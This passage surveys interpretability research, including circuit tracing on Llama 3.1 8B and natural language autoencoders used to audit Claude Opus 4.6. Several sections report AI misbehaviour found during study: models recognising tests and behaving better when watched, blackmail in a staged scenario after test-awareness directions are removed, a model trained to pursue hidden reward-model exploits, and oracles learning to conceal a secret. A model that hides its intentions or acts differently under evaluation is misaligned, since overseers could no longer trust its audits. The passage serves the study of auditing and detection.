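Arora and colleagues question whether tracing requires a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had found their features clearly better than neurons, but they set all weakly active neurons to zero for that comparison. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the obvious alternative of running the same tracing method on the unmodified neurons.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents …", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their contribution to this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

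faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with everything except the circuit averaged, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also averaged the circuit and left the rest unchanged, which should remove the preference. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the combined output of each block instead of the neurons inside it, which requires circuits about 100 times larger. The comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as cross-layer transcoder features.

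Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example. Their program found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 that had meaningful automatic labels. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", that matched the categories from Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

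The researchers knew which categories to look for when they picked the 23 neurons, so the matching groups are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The changed answers support a Texas step in a second model, without the reconstruction errors of a transcoder. Interpreting the neurons still takes human work, however. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

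## Turning activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation vector in a paragraph of English, whereas circuit tracing requires a person to label and group dozens of features or neurons before a mechanism makes sense. Anthropic trained such an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 and used it to audit the model before release, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

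### From an activation to text and back

Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text rather than a list of dictionary entries. It uses three copies of the language model:

1. The **target model** stays unchanged. The researchers run it on some text and record its activation vector h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
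2. The **verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One position in the prompt holds h itself instead of a word. The verbaliser then writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
3. The **reconstructor** reads only the description and outputs a vector. It has the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear step.

If V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor, training minimises

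loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description written by V(h)

The researchers first scale every activation vector to length 1. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent on the error ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between an activation h and the vector R(z) reconstructed from its description z. The verbaliser's output is a choice of words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning. For the open models, they sample several descriptions of the same activation, give each one the negative of its error as a reward, and make the better ones more likely.

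Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the description "a rhyme about a rabbit", the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from "a legal contract", the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, so training favours the first description.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 0.6–0.8.

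The loss does not require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the descriptions readable, but they also introduce a bias. Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries from the text alone, so the verbaliser begins by learning to guess what someone would write about the text.

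The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reading every token of a long transcript is also impractical, because each one needs its own paragraph. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that reading only 5% of the tokens, chosen mainly by their place in the chat format, kept about 96% of the success rate of reading them all on three of their four datasets.

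Verbalisers may also help label the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbaliser the direction of a dictionary entry instead of an activation and got passable labels for some entries. They describe the experiment as very unscientific.

### How activation oracles differ

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, and training it requires examples with known answers. For instance, researchers might tell a model to work quantum mechanics into its next reply and record its activations later in the conversation. Because they know what they told the model to do, they can train the oracle to answer a question about that reply. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers for training, and its verbaliser works without a specific question.

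A question lets an auditor look for something specific, but it also gives the oracle a hint. If the auditor asks whether the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into an oracle and found that rewording a question could move its scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

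An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without using it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

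### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to treat small cues as evidence of the user's "real" native language.

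This suggested a fault in the training data. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess that language from an English prompt. The researchers searched for such examples and found them, which strongly supports the hypothesis because the data exist independently of the verbaliser. Retraining without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

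The descriptions were useful here even though many of their details were wrong. A researcher with an oracle or a probe would have needed to suspect the user's language beforehand.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph of the reply supported this.

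### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment from Claude 3.5 Haiku, giving Opus 4.6 the same first line about a man who grabbed a carrot. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, so they edited it to test whether this plan affected the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a steering direction:

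d = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes whatever they have in common, including shared errors.

At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planned rhyme, so part of the problem may be that the Opus autoencoder reads the wrong layer.

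The edit contained the word "mouse", so perhaps it only made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but added that it would be rewarded for even ones, and it nearly always chose an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not name the answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

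### False details

The unedited rabbit description also referred to a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which the text did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They studied these errors by running the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and judge whether the text supported them.

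Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a source the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* (the annals of the Joseon dynasty). Like this one, most false claims were at least loosely related to the text.

The researchers also compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more often true. However, neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so agreement among these descriptions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

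The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The loss helps explain why. If "a rhyme about a rabbit, from an old book" leads the reconstructor to the same vector as "a rhyme about a rabbit", the verbaliser gets the same reward for both, whether or not there is a book. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

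All these tests concern claims about the text. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which nobody can check against the transcript. Themes and repeated claims might also be more reliable in such cases, but the study can't show this.

### Reading the activation or the transcript?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked their autoencoders' progress with five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. Accuracy on one classification test, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five. The tests are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that reading activations has any advantage over reading the transcript.

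The same doubt affects one of the main uses of the method. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But a verbaliser could produce this result by recognising that the text looks like a benchmark problem.

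Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model with a direction for "this is a test". Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned being tested. This is better evidence, although steering may also have changed the text of the replies. The researchers recommend using the rates only for comparison, because flagging a transcript based on any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

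A verbaliser could also draw on its own knowledge. In an auditing game, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The altered model had learned about these biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models scored such recipes higher. Agents with a verbaliser but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

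The verbaliser's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from them. When a description mentioned the study, the verbaliser may have recalled it instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor who wants to uncover the secret may not mind, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation. But this possibility makes the description weaker evidence of what that activation contained.

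Torrielli and colleagues ran an experiment that largely avoids both problems. They used twelve fine-tuned copies of four open models for which Anthropic had already released verbalisers. Each copy was trained to hint at one of three secret words ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The verbalisers had not been trained on these copies. No prompt contained any of the secret words, and copies of the same original model received identical text. In that shared text, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's at no more than 2.8%. Neither a summary of the transcript nor the verbaliser's own knowledge could have produced this difference, since the copies shared both the text and the verbaliser.

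Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the same four verbalisers on vectors that no transcript had produced. They took the activations for words such as "king", "man" and "woman", and calculated

king − man + woman

which should be close to "queen". The descriptions named the target word in 80–87% of cases and hardly ever mentioned the word that had been subtracted. The verbaliser might have written "woman" and then "queen" by association, but descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often. The results don't show that the verbalisers read ordinary activations accurately, but they do show that changes to a vector can produce sensible changes in its description.

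### Details that don't affect the reconstruction

If a description can get full marks with a false detail in it, how many of its details matter to the score at all? Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time:

grounding of a claim = reconstruction score with the claim − score with a false alternative

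On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. But only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a measurable effect on the score. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Paraphrasing a description hardly changed its score, while hiding its content words lowered it sharply. Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on a description's gist, and that many of the specific facts were never in the activation.

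Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap by using a released reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions matched an activation. It picked correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described an activation from another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment treats the verbaliser's original description as true, so some of the errors may come from descriptions that were already wrong. Even so, a high reconstruction score is not enough to trust a particular sentence.

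The two modules could also develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser might write "red" whenever a box is blue, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "red" back into the activation for blue. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the text would mislead a person. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were all known, and such codes appeared in all five standard runs. A separately trained reconstructor exposed them. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the affected parts of the stories influenced the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% did with the separate one, while true claims kept their influence.

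The large autoencoders have so far shown little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï had another model rewrite the descriptions, which removed only 2.1% of the difference between a correct description and one of another activation. Private codes are a real risk of the training method, but they are probably not why the released versions get details wrong.

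### Three proposed repairs

Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training loss that compares true descriptions with false ones. A common form of such a term is

max(0, m − score of the true description + score of the false one)

where m is the margin by which the true description should win. If m is 0.1 and the scores are 0.80 and 0.79, the loss is 0.09, and training pushes the scores apart. The term would reward the details that reconstruction ignores. It needs pairs of true and false descriptions, however, and researchers can currently make these reliably only for facts in the transcript. Nobody has a similar list of true statements about a model's intentions.

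Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the activations, and their error is added to the model's loss, which keeps those facts readable. In the artificial stories, sentences from new verbalisers then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, without private codes, and the model's predictions barely worsened. The results were weaker for a real language model, Pythia-160M. New probes detected the chosen content with an AUC of at least 0.95, but the verbaliser's sentences gave it correctly only 44–46% of the time, up from almost never.

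The probes can also check the verbaliser. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include lies while keeping their reconstruction scores high, the RECAP probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on an ordinary model. But RECAP can't repair a finished model without more training, and it protects only facts that somebody chose beforehand, so it would not have covered an unexpected problem such as the Russian replies.

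Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address verbalisers that answer from their own knowledge. When asked who hosted an awards ceremony, for example, a verbaliser may supply a plausible name that was not in the activation. Their method, AVPO, first reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from that text alone, so a person can see where a wrong answer came from. They trained the first step to favour reconstructions that preserved the main idea, details, names and numbers.

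AVPO beat the best existing question-answering method by up to 17.1 percentage points on the main idea and 9.3 on details. The texts had at most 64 tokens, and the best version for Llama 3.1 8B became very repetitive in 37% of its outputs. The scores measure only how well AVPO recovers the input, which an auditor usually has already, and not whether it can reveal a plan or suspicion that the model never wrote down.

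### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a different way to read activations as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, examines how an activation affects the words the model itself might use, now or later. The method does not train a second model to write descriptions.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation h at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian, and they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

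J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by this table and then by the model's output weights W gives a score for every word in its vocabulary:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Averaging over prompts removes effects that are specific to one context and leaves the words that the activation generally makes more likely. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. It also gives each word a direction. The J-space consists of every vector that one can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

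When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this on two tasks, in which the model had to name something it had just thought of, such as a sport, or answer questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider.

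| What the researchers swapped | Swapped item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance but produced most of the effect. The remainder had a small effect, which nearly disappeared when the researchers kept the J-space from changing, so most of that effect also depended on the J-space.

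Other tasks hardly used the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued it in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with line breaks in about the right place, so it must have been tracking the line's length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active J-space contents left fluency and simple factual recall mostly intact but reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing.

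The lens also supports the idea that models can recognise tests without saying so. While Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model normally never blackmailed anyone in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for these words. This is causal evidence, which counting mentions of tests in a verbaliser's descriptions can't provide, although it comes from Sonnet 4.5 rather than Opus 4.6.

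These results show that a model can use information without being ready to put it into words, but that information may still be describable. More than 90% of a typical concept's representation lies outside the J-space, yet a reconstructor could still learn to produce all of it from the concept's name. The lens also covers only single-token words, so it may miss concepts whose names take several tokens.

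Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about information that a verbaliser can't express. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The line-break task is a simple way to study this problem because the correct length is known. If a verbaliser's descriptions mentioned the length while the model was just continuing the text, verbalisers could express at least some information outside the J-space.

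## Whether a reliable reading is possible at all

If a verbaliser can't describe a backdoor's trigger, better training might solve the problem, or the trigger might be something no sentence can describe. It is similarly unclear whether the failures of other methods can be fixed. Even if every method so far has been unreliable, a new one might succeed, so past failures alone don't establish the much stronger claim that no method can ever be reliable.

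In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team endorsed something close to the weaker claim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with progress, but "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment".

Nanda, who leads the team, had come closer to the stronger claim in a personal post that May, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He explains why he thinks human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, however far the field advances, though he calls this a very strong statement and is not that confident in it. He makes no prediction about what large numbers of advanced AI researchers might discover. His standard is high, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that behavioural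 tests can meet it either.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott are more dismissive. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that explaining a model through its neurons and circuits may be the wrong approach, and that "we should assume it will not work out". They are advising researchers on where to put their effort, and don't claim to have proved that success is impossible.

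### Several explanations for the same network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the right answer for every input, but only the first involves checking whether both inputs are 1.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to assign every neuron in each of these circuits a logical step, such as "A and B", that fitted its activations. There were 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or more than 45,000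 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the steps of either formula under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions.

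If incompatible explanations all pass a method's tests, passing the tests can't show which explanation is right. Explanations can differ without conflicting if they describe a network at different levels. The "clock" and "pizza" accounts of modular addition, for example, may both be versions of one more abstract algorithm. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by calling two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, yet propose different steps or assign the same steps to different neurons. The two XOR formulas are at the same level, so a difference in levels can't reconcile them. A network with spare neurons might compute XOR in several ways at once, so some of the rival explanations could be true together, but this is unlikely to account for tens of thousands of them.

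A reading can be reliable without being unique, provided that all the explanations that fit the evidence agree on the question being asked. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view of this kind, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Every explanation they found for their XOR network predicts the right outputs. But the explanations disagree about whether the network ever checks that both inputs are 1, so an auditor who wanted to know that would need a stricter test. One option is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Arora and colleagues did something like this for Llama 3.1 8B when they checked both that a circuit could produce the behaviour alone and that disabling the circuit removed the behaviour.

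Language models also handle far more varied inputs than an XOR network does. This variety might rule out most of the alternatives, but nobody has shown that it does. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Concepts without names

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that researchers only assume that a model reasons in steps a person could grasp. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space instead of the one beside it, because too many small influences contributed. The same may be true of a large model's decisions. They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something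 far smaller.

The size argument is convincing for a complete explanation. It fits the modular-addition network, where a short formula captures the computation and could replace the network. But most readings have a narrower purpose, such as finding out whether Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it used the rigged calculator. The alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, representation engineering, also depends on nameable concepts. It finds and changes patterns across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest, which would be impossible if models had no concepts that people recognise.

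Some of a model's concepts could still be beyond us. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a system that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Their method had four steps:

1. They used AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves to find directions in the activations that lay behind its plans. For each concept, they chose the vector with the smallest total weight that met their conditions.
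2. They kept only directions with information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They tested whether each concept could help another AI system that did not already know it, and discarded those that did not help enough.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

In one position, most players would capture with the rook and continue on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side.

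All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices in example positions. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves. So people can learn a concept even if it is missing from human games.

The study doesn't show that most machine concepts are like this. Step 3 removed the concepts that were hardest to teach, there were only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The method also assumed that each concept was a direction, so it would have missed any that were not.

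The grandmasters also didn't need names for what they learned. Schut and colleagues accept that communicating such concepts may require new language, and they avoided the problem by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. Likewise, a researcher could test a reading that nobody can put into words by checking whether a person who has studied examples can predict when the feature is active, instead of checking whether a label predicts it. That would work best in fields like chess, where experts already know most of the surrounding concepts.

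### Features that are not single directions

Dictionaries, probes and steering usually treat a feature as one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two directions. Some two-dimensional features can be split into two simpler ones, such as latitude and longitude if they vary independently. Others combine features that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it in either of these ways.

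The days of the week are their best-known example. Suppose a model places the days evenly around a circle, at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d is 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate can't distinguish them. The second coordinate can, but it puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. Only the two together preserve the order of the week.

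Engels and colleagues found circles like this by grouping similar entries in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

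Manifolds like these (smooth shapes, such as curves or surfaces) cause problems for a dictionary of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders tend to break a curved feature into many overlapping pieces, each with its own entry. Two training runs might therefore divide the same circle differently, which could partly explain why dictionaries are unstable. A label for one piece may also mean little without the others.

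Steering in a straight line can fail for a similar reason. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday in the formula above is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by Daniel Wurgaft and others, shows this with a model that generates pictures of a car on a hill. Steering in a straight line between two positions blurred the car or put it in an ambiguous place, while following the curve of the model's own activations moved it smoothly up the hill.

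A reading is still possible, because researchers can look for shapes instead of directions. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes by grouping dictionary entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They consider this method unreliable, because many entries respond to several things, but the best one available.

A more worrying problem is that researchers can find the right shape and misunderstand its role. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A researcher who saw only the circle might naturally assume that the model moves halfway around it.

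Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then gave the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally gets such questions right. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and they respond in cycles such as 2, 5 and 10, as expected for decimal arithmetic, not in cycles of 12. The experiment by Engels and colleagues could not have shown which way the model adds, because changing the starting day changes the answer either way.

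Even the circle may not be quite what it seems. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate points:

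- Clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
- When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, and not around the circle towards the other day.

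Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model's answers change smoothly as one steers around the circle of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues could reproduce this only when they steered near the output. When they steered in an early layer, the answer hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days. They acknowledge that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept and that colours, for example, might behave differently. Their result shows that a smooth curve drawn through seven points is not evidence that the model uses the space between them, though it doesn't undermine the circular order of the days.

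### Showing that something is absent

An accurate reading of a network can still leave out what matters most. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception, since even if they understood 99% of it, the deception might be in the other 1%. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short explanations tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous mechanism before anyone examines it, and s the probability that an examination finds the mechanism if it exists. If there are no false alarms, then

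probability that it exists, given that nobody found it = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10%. If an examination that detects 80% of such mechanisms finds none, the probability falls to 2.2%, which is a useful reduction. Lowering it to 0.1% would require detecting about 99.1% of them. The harder problem is that nobody knows s, the share of mechanisms an examination detects. Researchers can estimate it by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many they find, but natural ones may be harder to detect.

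One commenter on Nanda's post suggests a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Others doubt that this is practical. One knows of no explanation that accounts for more than 20–50% of the part of a model it covers, even when that part is small. Another worries that the part researchers think they understand could also contain hidden information, for example in the exact sizes of its activations.

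Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. By the same calculation, if a second, independent test that also finds 80% of dangerous mechanisms finds nothing, the probability falls from 2.2% to 0.4%. But the second test adds little if both fail for the same reason, for example because a model can fool them in the same way.

Many uses of interpretability don't require proof of absence. The researchers who traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data only needed to find one real cause, and they could confirm it by looking at the data. Google DeepMind gives another example, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this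 with very little understanding of the rest of the model, but they had to consider whether the steering had caused the misbehaviour in some other way.

Proof of absence matters when a developer wants to rely on a clean result, for example to give a powerful system control of something important without other safeguards. The argument from incompleteness is then a serious problem for every kind of method, including behavioural tests.

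### What three programmes would accept as success

In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the most ambitious target, which is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott also report his hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Success would mean that an examination usually finds what is wrong with a model, including problems nobody suspected. It would not require naming every feature or finding a unique explanation for every circuit.

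The word "most" makes this target easier to reach than Nanda's standard. A method that found 80% of problems would arguably meet it, but would still leave the 2.2% risk in the example above. An accurate partial reading could be enough for the other uses Amodei has in mind, such as explaining decisions where the law requires an explanation, and learning biology from models that predict protein and DNA sequences.

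Google DeepMind's team judges methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. Other proxy tasks include finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model, and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and tries complicated ones only if those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda says he is a big convert to probes.

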